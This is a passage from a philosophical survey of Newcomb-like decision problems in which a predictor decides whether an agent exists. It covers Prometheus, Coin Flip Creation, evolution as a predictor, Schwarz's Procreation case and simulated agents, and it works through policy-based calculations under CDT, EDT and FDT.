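Cosmologists and philosophers have a similar dispute about whether our own existence is evidence that life is common in the universe. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) compares several principles for such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, someone's existence supports whatever hypotheses make that existence more likely. The self-sampling assumption takes the reasoner's existence as given, so the initial probabilities should already account for it. The two can give different results if an agent doesn't know how selective its creator was. Suppose the creator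 was either a god who used every blueprint or one who used a tenth of them. The agent's existence favours the first god by ten to one under the self-indication assumption and favours neither under the self-sampling assumption. In HonoreDB's problem, Omega has already said how Prometheus chose, so under either assumption an agent that exists can be sure that Prometheus expected it to one-box.

So the commenters who took Prometheus's expectation as settled were right about what the agent should believe, but it doesn't follow that the agent should take both boxes. An updateless agent can compare policies without assuming that it exists, just as it can compare them without assuming that the million it sees is there. Another commenter observed that "I already exist" justifies taking both boxes only if "I can already see the million" does too. Causal and evidential theorists accept both arguments.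 Someone who would one-box even when the million is visible can't accept the argument from existence without explaining how the two games differ.

### The empty box that nobody sees

Some agents in the transparent version see an empty Box B, while nobody in Prometheus's game sees anything comparable. A commenter who disliked the transparent version complained that a one-boxer has to commit to taking an empty box to make sure that it is full. Someone else replied that this doesn't count against one-boxing for Prometheus, because the agent never encounters an empty box. It is also a weak objection to one-boxing in Arbital's form of the transparent version, where the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

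The agent can observe only one thing, so it has two possible policies instead of four. Prometheus also has an easier task than a predictor who must show every agent a forecast. An agent determined to defy him would take both boxes on hearing that he expected it to take one, but he can foresee this and choose not to create that agent.

A variant with transparent boxes tests whether the missing observation changes what the agent should do. The predictor invites only people it expects to one-box on seeing a full Box B, so every player sees a million dollars. Other people never hear about the game and get nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, a policy of one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and a policy of two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010.

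The gap between the policies is almost the same as in the ordinary transparent version, and a player who updates still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. Neither side has a reason to change its answer just because no player sees an empty box. The invitation game differs from Prometheus's in that people who receive no invitation exist. They could have heard about the game earlier and resolved to one-box, and they are worse off without the million.

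### Too late for insurance

An agent that expects to play the transparent version has good reason to want a one-boxing policy before it sees the boxes. *Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017) argues that an agent can never be in this position about its own existence, because "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late". Armstrong accepts that an agent profits from committing to pay in counterfactual mugging if it does so before it knows how the coin landed. If it first hears of the game when Omega tells it that it has lost, paying gains it nothing. He argues that an agent whose own creation was uncertain is always in this second situation, since the outcome is settled before it can commit to anything.

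Armstrong mainly argues against the idea that agents should honour a bargain with all the agents that might have existed instead of them. In his example, Omega says there was an even chance that someone with radically different and stupid values would have been born in the agent's place. If the two had negotiated beforehand, each might have promised to serve the other's values a little. The agent that exists gains nothing by keeping such a promise. Armstrong allows for exceptions if a large network of agents enforces the bargain, if worlds without the agent are real and the agent cares about what happens in them, or if the agent is unsure whether it is a simulation.

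Armstrong's argument explains how an agent can consistently one-box in the transparent version and still take both of Prometheus's boxes. In the transparent version, the agent can adopt a one-boxing policy while it still has something to gain, then keep to it when it sees the million. One commenter asked what would change if the predictor had filled Box B before the agent was born. An agent that heard of this game as a child would not yet have seen the box. If its choice and the forecast depended on the same decision procedure, it could still regard a one-boxing policy as making a full box more likely. An agent in Prometheus's game has no similar reason to adopt the policy, because it already exists by the time it can choose one.

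*Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a related distinction. In some problems, an agent expects, when it chooses, to get more for itself by reasoning from an earlier point of view. In others, including counterfactual mugging, the gains go only to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. A decision theory can secure the first kind of gain without pursuing the second. Prometheus's game fits neither description well. Paying the $100 doesn't benefit the agent, but it doesn't benefit another possible self either, because the agent that pays is the same one that benefits from being created.

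The agent had no chance to commit itself before Prometheus chose. A convinced updateless theorist won't see this as a problem, since Dai's agent doesn't need to have had one. But it weakens the usual appeal to what the agent would have wanted to bind itself to do, since the agent did not yet exist and so could not want anything.

### A creator who settles the choice

Some of HonoreDB's readers objected that an agent Prometheus selected for one-boxing has no real choice. They said it makes no sense to ask what the agent should do, because it will do what its blueprint leads it to do. A later problem makes this objection much stronger.

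In *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017), Johannes Treutlein describes a problem he calls Coin Flip Creation. Omega tells the agent that it tossed a coin on the day it created the agent. If the coin landed heads, Omega built the agent to one-box in this game and put $1 million in the closed box. If it landed tails, Omega built the agent to two-box and left the box empty. The agent doesn't know how the coin landed.

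Under EDT, the agent should one-box, because one-boxing would show that the coin had landed heads. EDT gives a different answer in the Prometheus problem, where the agent already knows Prometheus's opinion. A CDT agent takes both boxes, since it can't influence the coin, and Treutlein thinks a TDT agent would too, because the coin doesn't run anyone's decision procedure. Treutlein was unsure about UDT. One commenter argued that the choice determines which of the two worlds the agent is in, since an agent that one-boxes could not have been in the tails world.

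*No, EDT did not get it right all along* replies that there is no decision problem here, because the toss determined both the money and the choice, so it is pointless to ask which procedure the agent should run. Treutlein had anticipated this objection and noted that physics determines everybody's choices, including those in Newcomb's problem. The paper grants that Newcomb's agent is just as predictable, but holds that the predictor, unlike the coin, responds to how that agent decides.

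A commenter on Treutlein's post illustrates the point with three teachers, who teach CDT, EDT and a policy-based theory. Each raises two of Omega's children, one from a heads toss and one from a tails toss. Whatever they are taught, every heads child takes one box and finds the million, and every tails child takes both and finds only the thousand, so EDT's pupils do no better than the others. Treutlein replies that Omega could have built each child to be convinced only by the right teacher. The choices would then still correlate with the money, but no theory would have made anyone richer.

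Prometheus, by contrast, chooses among blueprints without altering them. A person who thinks the problem through and decides to take one box does so because of that reasoning, and Prometheus guessed where it would lead. His agents therefore have as much of a choice as the agents in Newcomb's problem. An agent he expected to one-box can still take both boxes, as 25 of the 500 people in the earlier example do.

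### Is it worse never to have existed?

The calculation treated never existing as something that could happen to the agent, and gave it a value of zero. HonoreDB expected some readers to object that they would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. HonoreDB disagrees, and prefers a universe that includes HonoreDB.

According to person-affecting views in population ethics, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. When Prometheus files a blueprint away, this is bad for no one. On this view, never existing has no value for the agent, not even zero, and a case without a value can't be included in an average. If the agent leaves out such cases and compares only the lives that take place, two-boxing gives V + $200 and one-boxing gives V + $100, so two-boxing is better for every V.

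The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence always harms a person. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. If he is right, V is negative. At an accuracy of 0.95, an agent that values the harm at more than $94 should take both boxes even under a policy-based theory, because a two-boxing policy makes the agent less likely to be created and pays more if it is.

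However, one-boxers don't have to show that the people Prometheus rejected are worse off, because decision theory requires only that the agent prefer some histories of the world to others, and people have preferences about histories that don't contain them. Someone devoted to a cause may be glad to have lived because of what they did for it. For such an agent, V measures how much better the world is with the agent in it than without.

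V is harder to estimate if Prometheus's refusal to create the agent lets another person exist instead. A commenter on HonoreDB's essay says that an impartial agent wouldn't mind never having existed, because somebody else would presumably have been alive and happy instead. In that case, V is only the difference between what the two lives contribute, which could be close to zero or well below it, even if the agent has a very good life.

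### Total and average utilitarians

Another commenter says, without explaining why, that total utilitarians should one-box in Prometheus's game and average utilitarians should two-box. Total utilitarians want to maximize the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarians want to maximize the average.

Suppose 1,000 blueprints share the same policy. If the policy is to one-box, Prometheus creates 950 people whose lives are worth V + $100 each. If it is to two-box, he creates 50 people whose lives are worth V + $200 each. One-boxing gives the higher total whenever V is above −$94, as in the calculation for a single agent, so a total utilitarian should favour it in those cases. An average utilitarian should favour two-boxing because the average life is worth $100 more.

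But the second result depends on there being nobody else in the world. Add 10,000 other people whose lives are worth W each. Under a one-boxing policy the overall average is

(10,000 × W + 950 × (V + $100)) / 10,950

and under a two-boxing policy it is

(10,000 × W + 50 × (V + $200)) / 10,050

If Prometheus's people have lives as good as everyone else's, so that V equals W, one-boxing raises the average by $8.68 and two-boxing raises it by about $1. One-boxing raises it more because more people get money from the boxes, which outweighs the larger sum each two-boxer gets. One-boxing gives the higher average unless V is more than about $94 below W. In a populated world, an average utilitarian should usually agree with a total utilitarian about which policy is better. The commenter's verdict holds for a world containing only Prometheus's creations, or for one in which their lives are clearly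 worse than other people's.

Both calculations compare policies. A total utilitarian who instead treats the population as settled will take both boxes, because doing so adds $100 to the sum. Utilitarianism specifies what the agent should value, but not whether it may treat its own existence as settled.

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) shows how far a question about values can replace one about probability. Suppose a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and two people if it lands tails. Each person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and everyone makes the same decision. Total utilitarians count the gain twice when there are two people, so they should pay up to 67 cents. Average utilitarians should pay up to 50 cents. The two groups can agree on the probability of tails and still bet at different odds. Selfish agents could pay up to either amount, depending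 on what exactly they are selfish about. Applied to Prometheus, the same approach would replace the argument about updating on one's existence with an argument about how much to value lives that might not have happened. That seems to be progress, though people with different values would still reach different answers.

### When the creator asks for more than $100

Giving up $100 sounds like a small sacrifice for one's existence, so Aris Katsaris proposed a harsher variant. Each person chooses between horrible self-mutilation and $1 million, and Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose the mutilation. Katsaris would take the money. If Prometheus is right 99.99 percent of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money, but Katsaris is in the second group and already knows it.

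Let M be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as the mutilation. The policy of choosing mutilation is worth

0.9999 × (V − M)

and the policy of taking the money is worth

0.0001 × (V + $1,000,000)

If existing is worth $10 million (V) and the mutilation is as bad as losing $5 million (M), the policy of choosing mutilation is worth $4,999,500 and the policy of taking the money is worth $1,100. Once the agent exists, however, choosing mutilation leaves it $6 million worse off than taking the money. Mutilation is the better policy whenever V is greater than about 1.0001M + $100. An agent that chooses by comparing policies should therefore accept almost any injury that leaves it with a life somewhat better than not existing.

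Katsaris's case resembles one from Bentham's Bulldog, in which a predictor wakes only people who will later cut off a leg. The sleepers had lives before the predictor chose among them, so they could have wanted to commit themselves to the amputation. Katsaris's victims had no earlier life in which to want anything, so Armstrong's objection applies to them in full.

A policy of refusing protects FDT agents from blackmail, but it doesn't work against this Prometheus. If he foresees a refusal, he doesn't create the agent, which is a loss on the one-boxer's own assumptions. Another commenter proposes that everyone should refuse, so that creators like him have no reason to create anybody. If all possible people refused and he always predicted correctly, nobody would be mutilated, but nobody would have the lives that the victims would have thought worth the injury. Whether that is an improvement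 again depends on whether those missing lives count.

The variant differs from the original only in the stakes. Someone who would take one $100 box for Prometheus but refuse the mutilation isn't applying the policy calculation, unless they think the injury would make life not worth having. They may be willing to give up $100 because it is a small loss.

### Bob the Jerk

In Bob the Jerk, a problem from 2012, the possible creator is an ordinary person who doesn't exist. Omega gives the agent a machine that can create Bob, and the agent has to decide whether to use it. Bob is unpleasant and would make the agent's life worse. But if Bob had existed and the agent had not, Bob would have used such a machine to create the agent, provided he expected the agent to do the same for him.

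Let Y be the daily value of the agent's life without Bob, and let X be the amount by which Bob would reduce it. Suppose two worlds were equally likely at the start, one in which the agent exists and can create Bob, and one in which Bob exists and can create the agent. If the agent's policy is not to create Bob, it gets Y in the first world and nothing in the second, for an average of Y/2. If its policy is to create him, it gets Y − X in both. The agent should therefore create Bob if X is less than half of Y. For example, if Y is 100, refusing gives an average of 50 a day, while creating Bob gives 70 if X is 30 but only 40 if X is 60.

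The case for creating Bob depends largely on the assumption that the two worlds were equally likely. A full description of Bob must specify that he would create this particular agent, so it contains a description of the agent and much more. If more complicated descriptions are less probable, Bob was less likely to exist than the agent. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds in which the agent comes first for every one in which Bob does. Creating Bob then lowers the value of the agent's life in 1,000 worlds to give it a life in one more, and is worthwhile only if X is less than Y/1,001. Without some discount of this kind, the agent would have to fill the universe with imaginary people who would have done the same for it. It would also have to worry about an anti-Bob who would have created it only if it refused to create Bob.

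Comparing the descriptions isn't decisive, because the agent might be equally hard to describe. If the agent's policy is to create exactly the person who would have created it, a full description of the agent must also mention Bob.

Prometheus can make the odds even by drawing up plans for both people and tossing a coin to decide which one to create. Bob is then unnecessary. Prometheus can tell the agent that the coin landed heads, so he created it, and that if it had landed tails he would have created it only if he expected it to give him $100. He now asks for the $100. This is counterfactual mugging with existence as the prize, and before the toss a policy of paying was worth

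0.5 × (V − $100) + 0.5 × (V − $100) = V − $100

if the agent would also have to pay on tails. A policy of refusing was worth V/2, assuming a perfect forecast, so paying was better if V was above $200.

In HonoreDB's game, a two-boxing policy would probably have prevented the agent from existing in the actual world. Here the coin landed heads, and the agent exists whether its policy is to pay or to refuse. Its policy would have mattered only if the coin had landed tails, so the case for paying is weaker than the case for one-boxing in the original game. Armstrong's argument fits this problem exactly, because the agent would be giving up something real under an agreement with a person who never existed, and it could not have made that agreement before it existed.

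## Do evolution and parents count as predictors of this kind?

HonoreDB meant the Prometheus story as a trap for readers who would one-box. Unlike Prometheus, natural selection really did help determine who exists. The second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box* calls natural selection Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and argues that anyone who would one-box for Prometheus has the same kind of reason to have as many descendants as possible.

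The argument starts with ordinary explanations of purpose, such as that a knife has a handle so people can hold it without cutting themselves, or that people have eyebrows to keep sweat out of their eyes. Read literally, these explain why a thing exists by what it does later. Normally they are shorthand for a history of design or selection. HonoreDB thinks one-boxers should read them more literally, since they already hold that Box B is full because they are going to leave Box A behind. By the same reasoning, a person exists because they are going to have lots of children, and someone who has few is like a two-boxer.

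Evolution also shaped morality, so acting on this conclusion would often be harmless, but natural selection can also favour cheating, rape and murder. HonoreDB suggests only that people should weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else they value, not that they should always do what evolution favours. HonoreDB ends the essay by begging readers to refute it.

How much an agent should sacrifice depends on the strength of the link. Let V be the value of existing, and c the cost to the agent of having another child. Let p₁ be its chance of existing if its policy is to have the child, and p₀ the chance if its policy is to refuse. Having the child is the better policy when p₁ × (V − c) > p₀ × V, or

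c / V < 1 − p₀ / p₁

If V is $10 million and c is $200,000, refusing is the worse policy only if it cuts the agent's chance of existing by more than 2 percent. HonoreDB's critics say that refusing would not cut the chance at all, or not by enough to matter.

### Selection without a forecast

Many commenters objected that evolution has no foresight. It doesn't model anyone, and people who ignore their reproductive fitness go on existing.

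HonoreDB anticipated the objection that nobody can bargain with a mindless process, and answered that a physical law could fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem without changing what the agent should do. In the comments, HonoreDB added two mindless predictors. One is an evolutionary process that Omega has trained on copies of every human mind in chronological order. The other fills Box B if the past player who most resembles the agent took one box.

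These examples show that a predictor needn't have a mind or know that it is predicting. But both devices respond to something about the agent. A different agent would resemble a different past player, and Box B might then be empty. Natural selection has no such step. As one commenter put it, creating something because you predict it will work is different from killing things that don't work. The two processes can produce similar populations over many generations in stable conditions. But selection acts on a particular person's reproduction only after that person exists, and it affects who exists later.

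This objection doesn't threaten one-boxing with transparent boxes, because there the predictor did examine the agent.

### "My ancestors have already reproduced"

Another commenter wrote that Azathoth had already given them the existence they wanted, and that further reproduction was unnecessary. If this means only "I already exist", the argument has the same flaw here as in Prometheus's game, because it would also justify taking both boxes when the million is visible.

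Two other commenters worked out a version without this flaw. Suppose a predictor offers everybody the same game, expects everybody to take one box, and always fills Box B. Box A holds a white elephant that most people don't want but this agent values at $1,000. Nearly everyone leaves Box A behind, so the predictor is almost always right. But even before the game, a one-boxing policy is worth $1,000,000 to this agent and a two-boxing policy is worth $1,001,000. The agent should take both boxes because Box B would be full whatever its policy was, not because it knows that the box is full.

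Similarly, most people want children for reasons of their own, so a rule that "predicted" children for everyone would usually be right. But its accuracy would give someone who didn't want children no reason to have them. One-boxers can accept this objection, because the predictor in the transparent version fills the box for only some agents.

### Is it the smoking lesion again?

One commenter matched the Azathoth problem to the smoking lesion problem. Acting virtuously against one's drives corresponds to smoking. Genes that encourage such virtue correspond to the lesion, and a smaller chance of having been born corresponds to cancer. If the match holds, FDT has no difficulty with Azathoth, because under FDT an agent should smoke even though it should one-box in Newcomb's problem.

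A second commenter doubted the comparison with the lesion case, because the lesion produces a single urge, whereas people pass on their genes only if they ultimately decide to have children. That seemed closer to Newcomb's problem. The reply was that this decision affects whether the agent passes on the genes, not whether the agent inherited them.

The second commenter then applied the argument to a gene, G, that influences decisions about having children. If G led people to refuse to have children, ancestors who carried it would have refused, and the agent would not exist. But a gene that only influences a decision can have different results in different carriers, so someone with G can decide against children even though every ancestor who carried it decided to have them. A gene that always led its carriers to refuse would have died out in one generation, so nobody could have inherited it.

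A gene can sometimes act as a predictor, however. *Did EDT get it right all along?* discusses Caspar Oesterheld's Two-Boxing Gene, in which Omega checks only for a gene that correlates with the choice. Wei Dai pointed out that it matters how Omega found the correlation. If Omega studied people who follow UDT, and they all one-box, then whatever genes they carry will correlate with one-boxing. Their way of deciding then affects how Omega interprets the gene. Natural selection could work like this only if many of the agent's ancestors had decided whether to have children in the same way the agent does.

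Not every policy-based theorist can use the comparison with the smoking lesion, because EDT without updating tells an agent to abstain from smoking in the simple version of that case. Such an agent would also count its reluctance to have children as evidence of genes that made its existence less likely. This gives it a reason to have children, which it can dismiss only if the evidence is weak.

### Ancestors who never heard the argument

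The link between the agent's decision and its ancestors' decisions is probably weak. The ancestors never read HonoreDB's essay and presumably didn't ask what their decisions implied about their own existence, so any change the essay's argument made to the agent's decision would have no counterpart in theirs. One commenter compared bargaining with them to going to the market for a product you have thought of and finding that nobody sells it because nobody else has had the idea.

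HonoreDB had tried to block this reply by describing the decision more abstractly. Ideas that discourage reproduction have existed throughout history, and the agent's parents could also have reasoned themselves out of having children. Soares's *Notes on "Can you control the past"* gives this approach some support. He imagines Omicron, Omega's little sister, who can't foresee what a person will draw but can easily work out whether they will one-box. A person's method of solving one simple problem might exist in the past even though the whole person doesn't.

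Deciding whether to have a child is rarely such a simple problem, though. People consider their health, money and partners, and an ancestor who weighed the same things still wasn't asking whether a good policy required a child. The commenter with the market example described a planet where the link would be stronger because conditions stay almost the same for an immense number of generations. Every few generations the environment resets completely and only durable spores survive, so nobody can leave messages for the future. The inhabitants would keep meeting the same argument in the same circumstances.

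It isn't clear what the bargain would require on Earth. A reader asked whether to copy the behaviour that gave their ancestors many children or do what would produce many children now. HonoreDB described the first as obeying one's base desires and the second as engineering a retrovirus to turn the next generation into one's clones, and worried that the bargain might require both.

If the agent assigns probability m to its ancestors having decided by the same procedure it uses, so that a policy of refusing would have prevented its existence, it should make sacrifices worth up to m × V, where V is the value it places on existing. If m is 1 in 1,000 and V is $10 million, the limit is $10,000, which is much less than the cost of raising a child. HonoreDB's argument still holds in this weaker form, but it no longer has repugnant consequences unless the agent sets m implausibly high.

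According to a further comment, this sort of control shrinks as the agent learns more. A voter "controls" other voters only to the extent that the voter's own decision changes what they expect of the others, given everything else the voter knows. Voters usually know a lot about other people already, so little control remains.

If the agent learns that its ancestors reasoned differently, the link weakens, and an updateless agent can accept that. But the commenter also held that an agent can't control something whose state it already knows. A one-boxer who accepts this second claim must take both boxes as soon as it can see the million.

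### A predictor that copies the parents

One commenter tried to settle the matter with numbers. The example begins with an ordinary hidden version in which the predictor is right 95 percent of the time. One-boxing is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing is worth

0.95 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $51,000

The comment gives $50,950, because it leaves out the $1,000 in Box A when Box B is full.

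Next, the predictor uses a forecast for the person most similar to the agent. That person has a 95 percent chance of making the same choice as the agent. (The comment has "disagree" here, but its sums work only if the two agree.) The values stay the same.

Finally, the predictor predicts that the agent will choose as its parents did, and children do so 95 percent of the time. The agent exists only because its parents one-boxed, so Box B is certain to be full. The agent gets $1,000,000 for taking only Box B or $1,001,000 for taking both boxes.

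In this last game the predictor assumes that everyone will one-box. It is right about 95 percent of the people who exist only because 95 percent of them one-box. Its accuracy is 1 for one-boxers and 0 for two-boxers. EDT favours one-boxing only if these two accuracies add up to more than 1.001, so here EDT and CDT both favour taking both boxes.

HonoreDB objected that the same logic would lead to two-boxing in any transparent version of the problem. The objection is fair, because the calculation starts from the agent's knowledge that it exists. An updateless agent needs to know why children usually choose as their parents did. Suppose half of all possible parents one-box and only the money counts.

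| Reason for the agreement | Value of a one-boxing policy | Value of a two-boxing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing, with no shared decision procedure | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $500,500 |
| Parents follow the agent's own procedure 95 percent of the time | 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000 | 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $50,050 |

In the second row, the agent's procedure also determines what its parents probably chose, so the prior estimate of one half no longer applies. The commenter was right to take both boxes if the first row describes the family, but existing is not enough to justify that choice.

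HonoreDB thought that some real parents would never have had a child if they had expected it to turn out differently. Aris Katsaris, arguing with another commenter who favoured one-boxing, imagined a mother who had a child because she was 99.9 percent certain it would support the Boston Celtics. He called it insane to think the child must support the team even if it hates both the team and her, and compared this supposed obligation to an imaginary debt to one's ancestors.

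A one-boxer can agree without appealing to the child's existence. Before conception, the mother knew nothing about how this child would reason. Her confidence came from her own plans and from what children in such families usually do, and she would have been just as confident if the child were going to prefer another team.

### Procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues against FDT with a case he calls Procreation, in which a father doesn't have to predict his son because he faced the same decision himself.

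1. The son knows that having a child would make him miserable.
2. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.
3. To evaluate staying childless under FDT, he supposes that FDT recommends it. His father would then probably have stayed childless too.
4. The son would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to no life at all.
5. FDT therefore recommends having the child.

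A CDT son of the same father takes his own existence as given, stays childless and lives well. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here. FDT agents who refuse to pay blackmailers can at least point out that they rarely meet any, but in Procreation Schwarz can't find even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. He attributes this to FDT having agents suppose a change in what it recommends to anyone, not only in how they themselves are disposed to act.

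*Defending Functional Decision Theory* values a childless life at $1,000,000 and a life with children at $100,000, and uses a probability of 0.99. Under FDT, having a child is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and staying childless is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The CDT son compares $100,000 with $1,000,000. The post puts his advantage over the FDT son at $990,000, although its own figures give $1,000,000 − $99,000 = $901,000. That difference is still misleading, because the $99,000 accounts for the chance of not existing and the $1,000,000 doesn't. Among sons who exist, the difference is $900,000.

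The post replies that the comparison is unfair because the two sons face different problems with different probabilities. To test this against a fuller set of cases, suppose that fathers do what their theory recommends 99 percent of the time, that sons always do, and that never existing has a value of zero.

| | Average for a son who follows FDT | Average for a son who follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
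| Father follows FDT | $99,000 | $990,000 |
| Father follows CDT | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Schwarz compares a CDT son with an FDT son, both of whom have FDT fathers. Each son has a 99 percent chance of existing, though the two theories calculate that chance differently. The CDT son does far better on average, even when the average includes sons who are never born.

The post also offers a mirror case in which the father follows CDT, and claims that FDT sons would then live happily while CDT sons would almost certainly not exist. But the two kinds of son do equally well in this case, because a CDT father is equally unlikely to have either, and either would stay childless if he did exist.

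A better reply changes the problem so that father and son always share a theory, a version Heighn calls Procreation* in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*. FDT families have children and live miserably, while CDT families mostly die out. On the numbers above, FDT averages $99,000 and CDT $10,000. A commenter objected that the son already exists, so FDT wins only for someone who cares about how many possible worlds contain them. The disagreement does depend on whether the son's existence is taken as given. If the son was certain to share his father's theory, someone choosing a theory for the whole family should prefer FDT, but a son who already exists will still be $900,000 better off if he stays childless.

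In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the critic omnizoid says that the son in Schwarz's original case could do better by following CDT. Heighn answers that the son was choosing whether to have a child, not which theory to follow. This reply doesn't help FDT much, because the son can stay childless whatever theory he uses to justify that choice.

Other defenders question the father's part in the story. He would have had a reason to have a child only if his own existence had depended on it, and the same goes for each father before him. The first man in the line had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and the line would never have begun. A commenter in 2022 inferred that the father's choice must have differed from the son's in some way that breaks the link between them.

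Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. This is enough for the case to work. Because of the regress, the belief can't be true of every generation, but a son can still reasonably hold it about his father. The case is fragile, though, because FDT evaluates a procedure's output for a particular input. If the son learned that his father had wanted a child, or had never wondered whether his own existence depended on the decision, FDT would recommend staying childless.

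### When a maker is a predictor

Under FDT, a father can matter to the agent's decision because he solves the same problem, even if he forecasts nothing. Making forecasts may not be enough for an observer to matter. William MacAskill imagined a lesion that makes people tend to one-box, and an observer who fills Box B for anyone who has the lesion. He expected FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing because the observer makes predictions. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* rejects that inference, because the observer's forecast doesn't depend on the function that produces the agent's choice.

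To omnizoid, it seems irrelevant whether a predictor runs the agent's reasoning or relies on something else that predicts the result, since the payoffs and the odds are the same. A commenter on omnizoid's post answered that the influence runs only from the lesion to the agent's reasoning. This suggests testing whether the maker would have acted differently if the agent's reasoning had led to the other choice, with the lesion, the genes and the family history unchanged. Prometheus would have, if he worked through the reasoning that each blueprint would produce. MacAskill's observer and natural selection would not have.

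A maker can pass this test and still give the agent no reason to do anything in return for its existence. In Treutlein's second version of Coin Flip Creation, Omega again builds the agent to one-box or two-box depending on the coin, but then simulates the agent's decision and fills the closed box accordingly. Treutlein expects UDT to now recommend one-boxing, and finds this curious because the choice and the money correlate exactly as before.

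The change makes sense if the agent's reasoning is what counts, since that reasoning now determines what Omega puts in the box. But Omega would have created an agent whichever way the coin landed, and it ran the simulation only afterwards. So the agent can one-box to get the million, but not to secure its own existence. The same holds for a mother who foresees every choice her child will make and would have had the child anyway. A maker counts as a predictor as Prometheus does only if it responds to the agent's actual reasoning and creates the agent because of where that reasoning leads.

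One of omnizoid's cases, which resembles Katsaris's mutilation variant, meets both conditions. A maker creates only people she predicts will cut off their legs. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn accepts that these people should cut off their legs, because the maker also runs their decision procedure in her head when she considers whether to create them. omnizoid replies, much as Katsaris did, that the people already exist by the time they decide.

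## Does it matter that the agent might be the predictor's simulation?

omnizoid's reply, that the people already exist by the time they decide, assumes that they can tell. If their maker worked out their choice by running their thoughts in her head, someone may have faced the decision there before she created anybody.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by running a conscious simulation of the agent. The simulation also sees two boxes, has the agent's memories and believes it is about to choose. An agent in this position can't tell whether it is the simulation or the original. If it is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled Box B yet and will decide whether to do so based on the simulation's choice.

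Several people independently thought of the possibility that the agent is the predictor's simulation. Neal wrote a paper on it in the 1980s, which the journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* set it out in November 2005, and Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) used it to illustrate the dangers of fantastic assumptions. Lewis had come close in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict whether he would take his thousand was to make a replica of him and watch it choose. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such replicas without asking how they knew they weren't replicas themselves.

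### Why CDT can recommend one box

Suppose that the agent cares only about the original's money, and let p be the probability that it is the simulation. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000 whatever Box B holds. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in Box B. By CDT,

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when p, the agent's probability of being the simulation, is above 1/1001. An agent that gives itself only a 1 percent chance of being the simulation should still take one box, which is better by $9,010 on average.

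Neal sets p at one half. His table of what the original receives shows why the dominance argument fails here.

| Situation of the agent who is choosing | If it takes one box | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Original, and the simulation took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Original, and the simulation took both | $0 | $1,000 |
| Simulation, and the original will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
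| Simulation, and the original will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in the first two rows and worse in the last two. With p at one half, one-boxing is better by $499,500 under CDT, at any accuracy. Under EDT it is better by R × $999,000, or about $998,900 if R is 0.9999. The EDT figure is larger because one agent's choice to take one box is also evidence that the other will do the same. At an accuracy of 0.5, the choice provides no such evidence, so the two figures are equal.

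The two-boxer's argument from a fully informed friend also fails. If the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there, and Neal thinks a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking one box.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't simulate the agent perfectly might run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal works out the case of three. The original and the simulations each take one box with the same probability x, and they randomise independently. At least two of the simulations take one box with probability

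q = 3x²(1 − x) + x³

and the original receives, on average,

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − x)

The average is highest when x(1 − x) = 1/6,000, which makes x about 0.99983. The original then averages $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if everyone always took one box. The gain is larger when Box A holds more money. With $100,000 in Box A, the best x is about 0.983 and the gain is about $843. Occasionally taking both boxes raises the average because the original keeps the extra money when it does so, while a single simulation that takes both boxes can't change the majority.

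An agent reasoning from the inside reaches the same x. It has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and its choice then matters only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

3/4 × 2x(1 − x) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

which is zero at the best value of x. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to think of the original and its simulations as one person who must always choose alike.

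But the advantage is also negative when x is very small. An agent that is nearly certain the other instances will take both boxes can't get Box B filled by its own choice alone. Under CDT it should therefore take both too, even though it is three times as likely to be a simulation as the original. The threshold of 1/1001 therefore holds only if a single simulation determines the forecast. An agent that chose x for all the instances would avoid this problem, but it would then be choosing a policy.

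### When the agent sees a full box, a note, or its own existence

In the usual transparent version, the predictor needs to know what the agent would do if it saw a full Box B, so it shows the simulation a full box. An agent that sees the million could therefore be the original or the simulation. If it is the original, the money is there. If it is the simulation, what it sees is no evidence about the real box, which the predictor will fill only if the simulation leaves the $1,000.

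The same can happen in Bomb, if the simulated agent also reads a note about a bomb in Left, and in the Prometheus problem, if Prometheus tests each blueprint by simulating the person it would produce. The table compares the three cases, assuming accuracies of 0.99 for the boxes and 0.95 for Prometheus, and MacAskill's error rate for Bomb. The agent values its life at $10 million in Bomb and $1 million in the Prometheus problem. The value of p is based on how often the simulation and the original would each be in the situation the agent observes.

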